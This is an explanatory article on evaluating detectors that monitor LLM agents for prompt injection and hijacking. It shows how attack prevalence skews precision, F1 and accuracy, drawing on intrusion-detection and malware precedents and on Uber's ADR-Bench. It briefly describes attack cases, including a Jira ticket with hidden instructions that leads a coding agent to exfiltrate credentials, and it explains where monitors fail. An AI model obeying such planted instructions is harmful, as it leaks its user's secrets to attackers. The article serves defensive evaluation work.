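# Low attack prevalence in benchmarks for agent-security detectors

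## How the share of attacks changes a detector's scores

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, for example to read mail, open web pages, run code or send payments. The result of each call comes back to the model as text, some of it written by strangers. If a calendar entry or a product review contains instructions, the model may follow them instead of the user's, because nothing in the text reliably separates instructions from data. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the text in content that the agent later fetches. They call an agent hijacked if it acts on the planted text.

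A common defence is a detector, a second program that watches the agent and flags whatever looks malicious. Developers choose between detectors by their scores on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled attacks and harmless cases. The share of malicious cases, called the prevalence or base rate, is probably far lower in real traffic than in these collections. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of the sessions that a security team audits, whereas a benchmark needs many attacks to measure how well a detector works. Prevalence drastically changes some of the usual scores and has no effect on others.

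Detectors also differ in what they judge. Some screen incoming text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that read every tool output before the agent does. Others judge one action at a time. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), models check a coding agent's action against 23 rules, each describing a hazard that would justify blocking it. Abbasi and colleagues study detectors that score a whole trace, the record of a session with its tool calls and their results. These detectors run after the session has ended, and an alert sends the session to an analyst.

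### Four outcomes and the scores built from them

Each case is malicious or benign, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass. A flag on a malicious case is a true positive, and a flag on a benign one is a false positive, or false alarm. A malicious case without a flag is a false negative, and a benign case without a flag is a true negative. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that when a filter is placed in front of a model, a false negative lets the attack through, while a false positive stops a legitimate request from reaching the model.

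Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious cases that a detector flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is one minus recall. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that it flags. Because each rate is calculated within a single class, adding a million benign cases of the same kind to the test set changes neither recall nor FPR. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on the calibration of prompt-injection detectors, therefore treats the error rates at a fixed threshold as independent of the base rate (the share of attacks), but the risk in deployment as dependent on it. For the same reason, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares programs that look for fabricated citations mainly on recall and FPR, since the test sets held different shares of fabrications.

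Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. It mixes the two classes, and so does F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, mixes them too.

Most detectors produce a score and flag a case when the score passes a threshold, so each threshold gives its own pair of recall and FPR. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC or the AUPRC. The AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against FPR, equals the probability that a random malicious case scores higher than a random benign one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, whatever the prevalence. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier,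 2015) explains that random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which is 0.5 on a balanced set but 0.09 with ten negatives for each positive. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer the precision-recall curve for unbalanced data, though later researchers have questioned this preference.

### Precision at a chosen prevalence

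Suppose a detector with recall R and false-positive rate F examines N cases, of which a share π is malicious. It meets πN malicious cases and flags πRN of them. It meets (1 − π)N benign cases and flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the first count of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Researchers can therefore measure R and F on a test set with many attacks and then compute precision for any prevalence. This procedure is called reweighting.

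The odds form of the equation is easier to carry in the head. Dividing the malicious flags by the benign ones gives

π / (1 − π) × R / F

The posterior odds that a case is malicious, after a flag, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio R/F, where R is the detector's recall and F is its false-positive rate. Medical researchers use the same rule for diagnostic tests, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) set it out in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*.

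A detector with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2% has a likelihood ratio of 45. Here are its results on 10,000 sessions at four prevalences.

| Prevalence | Malicious sessions | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 97.8% | 0.94 | 94.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83.3% | 0.87 | 97.2% | 90% |
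| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31.3% | 0.46 | 97.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 200 | 4.3% | 0.08 | 98.0% | 99.9% |

Recall and FPR are the same in every row. After the second row, nearly all sessions are benign, so the number of false alarms barely changes, while the number of attacks falls tenfold with each row. On a balanced benchmark, an analyst would find 45 real attacks for each false alarm. At one attack in a thousand sessions, the analyst would open about 22 benign sessions for each real attack. Axelsson described this effect for intrusion detection in 2000.

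For at least half of a detector's flags to be right, its FPR must not exceed R × π / (1 − π). At a prevalence (π) of 0.1% and a recall (R) of 90%, that limit is about 0.09%, roughly a twentieth of 2%. Improving recall hardly helps, since at an FPR of 2% even perfect recall would raise the likelihood ratio only from 45 to 50. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against impersonation with synthetic media, gives a similar example. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. To keep that precision when 0.1% are attacks, it must wrongly interrupt no more than 0.1% of benign interactions. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it would not show the difference between the two settings.

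Detectors for prompt injection behave as the formula predicts. One that Shire and Kim trained has an F1 above 0.98 on its own test set and an AUPRC of 0.9985. With nine benign inputs for each injection, its precision is 0.893. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the posterior odds are about 8.3 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be about 75. That ratio implies a precision of 0.43 with 99 benign inputs per injection and 0.070 with 999, which Shire and Kim regard as the realistic number.

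A detector can also score well simply because attacks are rare. The last column of the table shows a program that never flags anything. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its accuracy is 99.9%, compared with 98.0% for the working detector, even though it catches no attacks. The share of unflagged sessions that are benign can be misleading too. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states the general rule that the rarer a disease is, the surer one can be that a negative result means no disease. In the bottom row of the table, about one unflagged session in 9,800 is malicious. With a detector that catches only one attack in ten, 99.9% of unflagged sessions would still be benign, because nearly all sessions were benign to begin with. Recall is therefore needed to determine whether a detector whose unflagged sessions are 99.9% safe catches most attacks or misses most of them.

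### Why recall can fall when attacks are rare

Reweighting assumes, as Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge, that a change in prevalence leaves the scores within each class unchanged. This is fine as algebra, but in practice other things tend to change when attacks are rare, and recall can drop for at least three reasons.

Most directly, a low share of attacks leads operators to raise the threshold. An operator who gets 200 false alarms for nine attacks will want fewer alarms, and a stricter threshold lowers both the false-positive rate (F) and recall (R). F usually falls by a larger proportion than R, which improves precision, but PIGuard, a released prompt-injection classifier, was an exception. Liu tested it on tool outputs built from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. PIGuard caught about 73% of the injected outputs and flagged 20% of the benign ones. When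 Liu set the threshold to flag only 1% of benign outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections, and its likelihood ratio (R/F) fell from roughly 3.7 to 2.1. The stricter setting would give an operator far fewer alerts, but a smaller share of them would be real.

The mix of cases may change as well. Usher-Smith and colleagues call the medical version of this the spectrum effect. A test's recall and FPR depend on which patients are tested, and studies that compare the plainly ill with the plainly healthy make the test look better than it is. They give the example of a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in a practice where 10% of patients with symptoms have one. A study comparing hospital patients with unrelated controls finds a recall of 97% and an FPR of 3%, which would give a precision of 78% in the doctor's practice. A study in the general population finds 72% and 8%, which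 lowers the precision to 50%, even though the doctor uses the correct prevalence in both calculations. Part of their explanation is that disease comes in degrees, which probably matters less for planted instructions, since these are either present or not, but the selection of cases matters just as much. A benchmark made up of blatant attacks and bland office tasks resembles the hospital study, while real traffic will contain subtler attacks and hard negatives, which are benign cases that resemble attacks and raise the FPR.

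The rarity of attacks may also affect the people who review alerts. Research on visual search suggests that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which observers searched scans, baggage images or simpler displays for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. When targets were rare, observers' ability to tell them from distractors did not measurably change, but their criterion for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations. That estimate may be somewhat inflated, since the smaller studies reported larger shifts. In some experiments the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found the same pattern in breast-cancer screening, where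 readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that readers found at 50%.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails to handle in a simulated clerical job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

A person who reviews alerts sees only the sessions the detector flags, so the prevalence of attacks among them equals the detector's precision. In the bottom row of the table, that is about 4%, well within the range used in most of the search experiments. If the reviewer dismissed a third of the real attacks, six of the nine sessions the detector caught would remain, and the system's recall would be 60% even though the detector's was still 90%. Applying the search experiments here assumes that people reading agent logs behave like people scanning images, which is reasonable but only a guess.

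### What counts as one case

Prevalence can be measured as a share of messages, tool calls or sessions. Runs in AgentDojo last only three to five calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes sessions of about 51 calls each, built by joining 20 to 30 tasks. Suppose that one such session in a thousand is hijacked and contains one malicious call. The prevalence is then 0.1% by session and about 0.002% by call. Both figures describe the same traffic, but a precision computed with one does not apply to the other unit.

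Error rates change with the unit too. If a detector makes n checks in a benign session, each with false-positive rate F, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

With an F of 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8% over four calls and 64% over 51. Suppose the detector from the table checks every call in sessions of 51 calls, and a session is flagged if any call in it is. Abbasi and colleagues found this decision rule in AlignmentCheck, a released monitor of agents' actions. Recall by session rises to 96%, partly because a false alarm elsewhere in a hijacked session also counts as a catch. But the FPR by session is 64%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 1.5. If one session in a thousand is hijacked, about 0.15% of flagged sessions are hijacked, compared with 0.1% of all sessions. To reduce the FPR by session to 2%, the detector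 would need an FPR of about 0.04% on each call.

Real errors are not quite independent. In a session with n outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm lies between F, the false-alarm rate per output, and n times F. It is closer to F when false alarms cluster in the same sessions. In Liu's measurements on AgentDojo, 97 harmless tasks produced 339 tool outputs, about 3.5 per task. A detector that flagged 3.5% of the outputs would have blocked 12.4% of the tasks, and one that flagged 30.1% would have blocked 69.1%, both close to what independence predicts. Alarms clustered more on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with about 2.3 outputs per task. There, the first detector flagged 5.1% of outputs but only 6.8% of tasks, where independence would give roughly 11%. A team that knows only the rate per output can't tell exactly how many tasks a detector would block, but it can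 easily count them.

Longer episodes widen the gap. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict when an agent is about to give a secret to another agent that keeps asking for it. At a threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked. Episodes with a persistent asker averaged about 20 scored calls. At that length, the formula predicts a false alarm in 64% of benign episodes, and Raghav reports that halting on any alarm would stop most of the benign episodes.

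Running several checks on each action can also increase the share of clean actions that are falsely flagged. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* tests each action against 23 rules. If each rule has an FPR of 2%, between 2% and 46% of clean actions could receive at least one false flag, and the share is 37% if errors are independent. The paper therefore counts the clean actions with at least one false flag, separately from the FPR pooled over rules.

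The right unit for counting false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag sends one call to a second, more careful check, false alarms should be counted per call. If it stops the task, as in Liu's setting, they should be counted per task, and if it makes an analyst open the whole session, per session. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests confining checks to high-value decision points, which raises the attack prevalence among the cases the detector checks. If only five of the 51 calls in a session can move money or data, and the detector checks only those, the chance of a false alarm in a benign session drops from 64% to about 10%. But the detector would then miss any attack that does its damage through one of the other 46 calls.

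## The precedent in intrusion and malware detection

Computer security researchers had to deal with rare attacks long before anyone built agents. Since about 1980, they have worked on intrusion detection systems, which read a computer's logs or network traffic and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. Some match activity against signatures, the patterns of known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it.

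### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examines how low an intrusion detector's false-positive rate must be for its alarms to be worth reading. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring prevalence when judging what a positive result means.

The argument starts from an imaginary installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Intruders make one or two attempts a day, and each attempt leaves traces in about ten records, a figure from an earlier study of break-ins on SunOS machines. With two attempts, 20 records in a million come from attacks, so the prevalence is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 50,000. Grouping the records into events of ten gives the same prevalence, two events in 100,000.

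Axelsson assumed that a single security officer, answering alarms alongside other duties, could tolerate about half of them being false. Nobody had tested this on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people would already have stopped trusting the system at that rate.

With perfect recall and an FPR of one in 100,000, the precision formula gives

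precision = (2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1) / (2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 + 0.99998 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.667

which Axelsson reports as 66%. In daily terms, the officer gets two real alarms and one false one. At a recall of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, precision is 58%. If the FPR rises to one in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even when the system catches everything. Axelsson's advice was to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to catch, and not with the number of harmless events. The detector used as an example earlier, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%, would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day here for fewer than two real ones.

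Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to meeting the requirement, including the best signature-based detector in a government evaluation, but Axelsson doubted that these results would hold in real use.

The weakness of Axelsson's calculation is that it relies on probabilities he called subjective. He asked for measurements to replace them. The acceptable FPR rises in proportion to the assumed number of intrusions, so with 20 a day instead of two, the officer could accept an FPR ten times as high. The figure of one in 100,000 therefore applies to one imagined site and isn't a standard for detectors in general.

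### Attack shares in the first public test sets

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the government evaluation, comparing intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999 with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In 1998, Haines, Kendall and colleagues simulated the traffic of a government site and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types over seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. The laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* lists 201 attacks of about 56 types in two weeks of test data.

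Attacks were rare in these recordings. The 1998 test data held 120 attacks, and Axelsson puts the evaluation's volume at 66,000 events a day. If the test weeks had five recording days each, as the training weeks did, there were 12 attacks a day, a prevalence of about 0.02%. This is nine times the prevalence in Axelsson's installation, but far below that of a typical benchmark.

The laboratory also reported false alarms per day, a figure an operator can interpret directly. The best systems in 1998 caught between 63% and 93% of the attack types they had seen in training, at ten false alarms a day. If those rates held for all 12 daily attacks, between 43% and 53% of alarms would be real. With Axelsson's two attacks a day and the same ten false alarms, the range would be 11% to 16%. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reported fewer than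 ten false alarms a day in the second round. Slides by Lippmann (1999) stated the goal of cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 to 1,000 while detecting more attacks.

Critics accepted the low share of attacks but objected to almost everything else about the traffic mix. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, pointed out that nobody had checked whether the simulated traffic set off false alarms at the rate real traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of harmless traffic that looks suspicious, such as storms of stray packets from badly written software. As far as McHugh could tell, the simulation left this traffic out, so the test lacked the hard negatives described earlier.

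The volume of traffic was also a problem. On four training days that McHugh sampled, the simulated base averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. McHugh expected false alarms to grow in proportion to traffic. If so, a detector that raised ten false alarms on the busiest of those days would raise nearly 100 a day in the university building, so a daily count of false alarms depends on the volume of traffic in the test.

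The mix of attacks was also odd. The evaluators used 114 attacks by ordinary users seizing full control of a machine, 34 break-ins from outside, 99 attempts to overload or crash a service, and 64 probes for weaknesses. Probes were by far the most common attack in practice, according to McHugh, so recall averaged over this mix would be a poor estimate of recall in use. DARPA nevertheless wanted a single number for comparing systems.

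KDD Cup 99, the data set that most later researchers used, came from the 1998 recordings but had a completely different attack share. Each of its records describes one network connection. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, counted the records in 2009:

| KDD Cup 99 | Records | Attacks | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 4,898,431 | 3,925,650 | 80.1% |
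| Training set without duplicates | 1,074,992 | 262,178 | 24.4% |
| Test set | 311,027 | 250,436 | 80.5% |
| Test set without duplicates | 77,289 | 29,378 | 38.0% |

A few attacks a day became 80% of the data mainly because each record is a connection, not an attack. An attacker who floods a server opens a huge number of connections, and each one was recorded as malicious. Two kinds of flood, smurf and neptune, make up over 71% of the test set. Removing duplicates halves the attack share to 38%, but that figure doesn't measure how common attacks are on any real network either.

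On the full KDD test set, a program that flags every connection has a precision of 80.5% and an F1 of 0.89. Tavallaee and colleagues mention that several research groups had reported a recall of 98% with an FPR of 1%, while commercial products hardly used anomaly detection. The attack share probably explains part of that gap, because a detector with that recall and FPR has a precision of 99.8% on the KDD test set and 0.2% at Axelsson's prevalence.

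The repeated records also distorted comparisons between methods. When Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard learning methods three times each, all 21 classifiers agreed on the correct label for about 87% of the test records, which made them hard to tell apart. One method, a support vector machine, scored only 65% on the original test set because it misclassified one record that appeared many times. It did better on a revised set, NSL-KDD, where that record appears once.

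### TESSERACT and the share of malware

Android malware research had a similar problem. Papers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, but Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, traced much of this success to how researchers had built their test sets. Some sets contained far too high a proportion of malware (spatial bias). Others let a classifier train on apps from the same period as the test apps, or from a later one (temporal bias).

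Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish spatial bias from the base-rate fallacy. Precision is supposed to guard against the fallacy, but it is itself inflated when the test set contains too much malware. When they randomly removed clean apps from a test set, precision and F1 rose while recall stayed the same.

TESSERACT recommends that the share of malware in the test set match the best estimate of its share in the wild. For Android, the paper uses 10%. An industry contact put the share at about 6%, a measurement study at 8%, and Google's own report at 6% to 10%, while 18.8% of the apps in AndroZoo, a large public archive, were malicious. Ten percent was a rough average that also provided enough malware in every month of data. The paper states that the right share depends on the domain, and that in some settings, such as records of programs downloaded to desktop computers, most cases are malicious.

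They then retested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In the table, a random split mixes apps from all three years, and a split by time uses 2014 apps for training and 2015–2016 apps for testing.

| Split | Malware in training | Malware in test | F1 of DREBIN | F1 of MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
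| By time | 90% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| By time | 90% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| By time | 10% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| By time | 10% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's best published score came from a test with 86% malware, close to the first row. Its F1 drops from 0.97 to 0.32 under the conditions in the last row, which Pendlebury and colleagues consider realistic.

The malware share explains only part of that. With 10% malware throughout, switching from a random split to a split by time lowers DREBIN's F1 from 0.91 to 0.58. For classifiers trained on 10% malware, the share in the test set has little effect, and DREBIN's F1 is 0.62 at 90% malware and 0.58 at 10%. These classifiers miss a lot of malware but flag few clean apps, so adding clean apps to the test set produces few false alarms and doesn't change the number of misses.

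The malware share of the test set greatly affects the F1 of the versions trained on 90% malware. MaMaDroid's F1 values of 0.96 and 0.30 imply a recall of about 97% and an FPR of about 50%. It flagged about half of all clean apps, but this barely lowered its F1 when the test set had hardly any clean apps. A program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 when 90% of the test set is malware, about the same as both classifiers in the third row.

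*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Under realistic conditions, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.47, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, had an F1 of 0.36. When the researchers split the data by time but used 90% malware in training and testing, the two detectors reached 0.80 and 0.84, which is worse than flagging every app. Kan and colleagues warn against treating 10% malware as a universal benchmark, because the real share changes over time.

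The rule applies only to the test set. Pendlebury and colleagues allow developers to train on as much malware as they find useful, and give a procedure for choosing the amount without looking at the test data. For MaMaDroid, the procedure gave a training set with 50% malware. This raised the average monthly F1 on a test set with 10% malware from 0.32 to 0.53, but it also raised false positives over the two test years from 274 to 4,160, so it may not be an improvement for the people who have to deal with them.

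### What Arp and colleagues counted

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. The reviewers found sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10%.

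Sampling bias covers any mismatch between the data and the world, so the 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten papers used too many attacks. The 10% figure is probably too low because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt and counted unsuitable performance measures as a separate mistake, which they found at least partly present in more than half of the papers. In a survey answered by 49 of the people who wrote the papers, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security research, but only 46% thought it easy to avoid.

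An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows that a realistic attack share is not enough for a reliable evaluation. They combined 10,000 clean apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones, taken first from Chinese app markets and then from Google's store. Malware made up 9% of the apps both times, but the DREBIN classifier's recall fell from 96% to 85%. In the first version, the web address of Google's store was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as clean, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

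For rare attacks, Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall and discussing how many false positives the benign cases will generate. When a test set contains too many attacks, they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure of agreement between predictions and labels. But MCC also depends on prevalence, which limits how much it helps. For a detector with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%, MCC is 0.88 on a balanced test set and 0.19 when one case in a thousand is malicious.

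They also note that people install malware much less often than experiments assume. The 10% in *TESSERACT* is the share of malware among apps in circulation, and a phone scanner would check a different mix. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested DREBIN with 10% malware, its monthly precision averaged about 75%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 27. If 1% of the apps that people install were malicious, its precision would be about 21%.

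### What carries over to agents

The same arithmetic applies to agent detectors, and researchers still tend to build test sets full of attacks, as Abbasi and colleagues found when they audited evaluations of these detectors. The distinction between training and test data should apply too. A developer can reasonably train a detector on thousands of injected sessions, as long as nobody estimates its precision in deployment from a test set with the same mix. Splitting the data by time, as *TESSERACT* does, seems just as relevant, since attackers can reword prompt injections at any time.

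Axelsson's numbers do not apply to agents, because agent sessions are far fewer than log events. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is hijacked. At a recall of 70%, the FPR must be no higher than about 0.07% for at least half of the alarms to be real. That limit is 50 times looser than the one for Axelsson's installation. If a hijack happens only once in 100 days, the limit is stricter than Axelsson's, but the workload stays small. An FPR of 1% means ten alarms a day, which one analyst might be able to read. The greater danger then is that the analyst stops reading them carefully after months of false alarms.

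Sessions are also much longer than packets or log entries, so each false alarm takes longer to review, but a longer trace may give the detector more evidence. Axelsson made a similar point in 2000, noting that an intruder posing as a legitimate user could leave traces in many more than ten records. He thought the right unit of analysis would differ between types of intrusion and types of detector.

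The consequences of an error may have changed most. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that machine learning had succeeded in many fields but rarely in working intrusion detectors, partly because both false alarms and missed attacks have serious consequences there. A false alarm takes up an expert's time, and a missed attack can do great damage. By comparison, an online shop loses little when it recommends the wrong book, and a spam filter can let some spam through as long as it doesn't throw away real mail.

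That reasoning assumes that a person reviews every alarm. In an agent system, a flag can instead start a second automated check, which takes some computing time and adds a short delay. The detector with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2% could pass whatever it flags to a second check with the same error rates. If the errors are independent, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 2,025. With one malicious session in a thousand, precision rises from 4% to 67%, while recall falls to 81%.

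Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the second check runs only on sessions that the first one flagged, and the benign sessions among them are likely to be the hard ones. If the second check wrongly confirms 20% of these benign sessions instead of 2%, the combined precision is only 17%. The developer therefore needs to measure the second check's FPR on benign sessions that the first one flags, since an FPR measured on ordinary benign traffic will probably be too low.

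## ADR-Bench, an enterprise benchmark with 14 percent malicious tasks

Uber monitors its employees' AI agents with a two-stage detector, in which a fast check passes suspicious sessions to a slower one. Li, Hu and colleagues at Uber, MIT and the University of Oxford describe the detector in *ADR* (2026), short for Agentic AI Detection and Response, and test it on their own benchmark, ADR-Bench. Of its 302 tasks, 42 (13.9%) are malicious and 260 are benign. That share is slightly below the range in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, where attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

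### What the tasks contain

Agents in ADR-Bench use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. The benchmark has 133 servers with 729 tools in total, and about one in five servers is malicious. Tasks take 28.5 tool calls on average, several times as many as a run in AgentDojo.

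Li and colleagues sort attacks into 17 techniques under five tactics, and the malicious tasks cover all 17. The techniques include indirect prompt injection; the rug pull, in which a tool changes its behaviour after users come to trust it; and resource exhaustion, in which an agent uses up computing capacity. The team took the attacks from earlier benchmarks, public incident reports and Uber's threat intelligence. One of the public incidents, AgentFlayer, starts with an email that automatically creates a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking software work. The ticket contains hidden instructions, and a coding agent that reads it collects credentials from the user's machine and sends them to the attacker.

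Some tasks are adapted from earlier benchmarks. To create new benign tasks, the researchers showed GPT-4 existing ones and asked for variants involving other business actions. These variants are probably less diverse than a day's work at a large company, which matters for the false-positive rate. The benchmark is public in Uber's *ADR* repository and uses fake credentials and emulated environments. The repository lists 303 tasks, one more than the paper.

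Li and colleagues also count a task as malicious when the agent breaks company policy, even if its actions are "not inherently malicious". That makes sense for a security team, which has to deal with both problems, but the 13.9% therefore includes policy violations as well as attacks. A company with stricter rules would have a higher prevalence even if its agents behaved the same way. Detectors that look only for prompt injection are also at a disadvantage under this definition, because they will miss most policy violations however well they detect injections.

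Most tasks in ADR-Bench are benign because most of what agents do in a company is harmless, whereas the existing MCP benchmarks consisted only of attacks. A false alarm at Uber can also trigger an expensive investigation, and a test set with few benign tasks understates that expense.

### How the detector works

A small program on each employee's computer runs every hour and reads the logs that coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code keep there. It uses these logs to reconstruct whole sessions, including the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The detector therefore examines the agent's actions after they have happened, like the trace detectors that Abbasi and colleagues study.

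In the first stage, triage, GPT-4o reads the session with a fixed prompt and looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that touch credentials, permission changes, and risky combinations of otherwise harmless steps. It closes only sessions that look clearly benign. In the second stage, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest. It can read a tool's source code to see what the tool really does, consult a library of known attack techniques, and check the company's policies. It chooses which of these to use for each session.

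A separate program, the Explorer, adds to the library before deployment. It mutates known attacks, runs the variants in a sandbox, and keeps those that get furthest, look most natural and would do the most damage. Another agent turns the successful ones into written guidance for the second stage.

On ADR-Bench, triage closed 40.7% of the tasks, or about 123, and sent about 179 to the second stage. At most 42 of these were malicious, so triage sent on at least 137 of the 260 benign tasks. Used alone, triage would have an FPR of at least 53%, far too high if an analyst had to review every flag. In ADR, a flagged task goes to the second stage instead, which adds about a cent and 27 seconds compared with closing it. The second stage dismissed all of those benign tasks, so it accounts for nearly all of ADR's precision.

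### Results on ADR-Bench and AgentDojo

Li and colleagues compared ADR with three published detectors:

- ALRPHFS comes from Xiang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *ALRPHFS*, who extracted a library of risk patterns from records of unsafe agent behaviour. The detector blocks close matches at once and reasons more slowly about unclear cases.
- GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check an agent's behaviour against 47 security policies.
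- LlamaFirewall is a set of guardrails from Meta.

They ran all four detectors on ADR-Bench and on 93 AgentDojo tasks, 38 with prompt injections (41%) and 55 benign. AgentDojo has no fixed share of attacks, and Abbasi and colleagues drew a set from it in which 85% of the traces were compromised.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | ADR-Bench: precision | AgentDojo: caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) | AgentDojo: precision |
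|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 1.000 | 38 | 3 | 0.927 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 0.333 | 32 | 3 | 0.914 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 0.231 | 27 | 8 | 0.771 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 0.167 | 37 | 21 | 0.638 |

Flagging ADR-Bench tasks at random would give a precision of about 13.9%. LlamaFirewall's precision was barely better, at 16.7%. It flagged 48 tasks and found eight attacks, and a random choice of 48 tasks would include at least eight about a third of the time. GuardAgent flagged 39 tasks and found nine attacks, which a random choice would match or beat about 7% of the time. Only ALRPHFS clearly did better than chance. It flagged 51 tasks and found 17 attacks, while a random choice of 51 would include about seven.

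Li and colleagues report that ADR's F1 is two to four times that of the other detectors, at 0.800 against 0.366, 0.222 and 0.178. But a program that flags every task would have an F1 of 0.244 on ADR-Bench, higher than GuardAgent or LlamaFirewall, so a multiple of their scores is weak evidence that a detector works well. Accuracy is no more helpful, since a program that flags nothing would be 86.1% accurate. ALRPHFS gets 80.5% on ADR-Bench while missing 25 of the 42 attacks, and Xiang and colleagues' headline result for it was an average accuracy of 80% on their own tests.

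ADR's lead is far too large to be chance, though it had some advantages. The library that its second stage consults is organised around the same 17 techniques as the benchmark. Uber also reruns both benchmarks before it changes a prompt or a model, so the tasks are not new to the people who maintain the detector. Still, ADR remained well ahead of the others when Li and colleagues removed the library. It caught 24 attacks with two false alarms in that test, judging by the recall and F1 they report.

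The comparison may also be unfair to some of the other detectors. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three guardrails: PromptGuard 2, which looks for jailbreaks; an auditor that reads the agent's reasoning; and a scanner for insecure code. Li and colleagues describe their version as Llama Guard 3-8B, a different classifier, combined with heuristic rules, so its score may not apply to the system Meta released.

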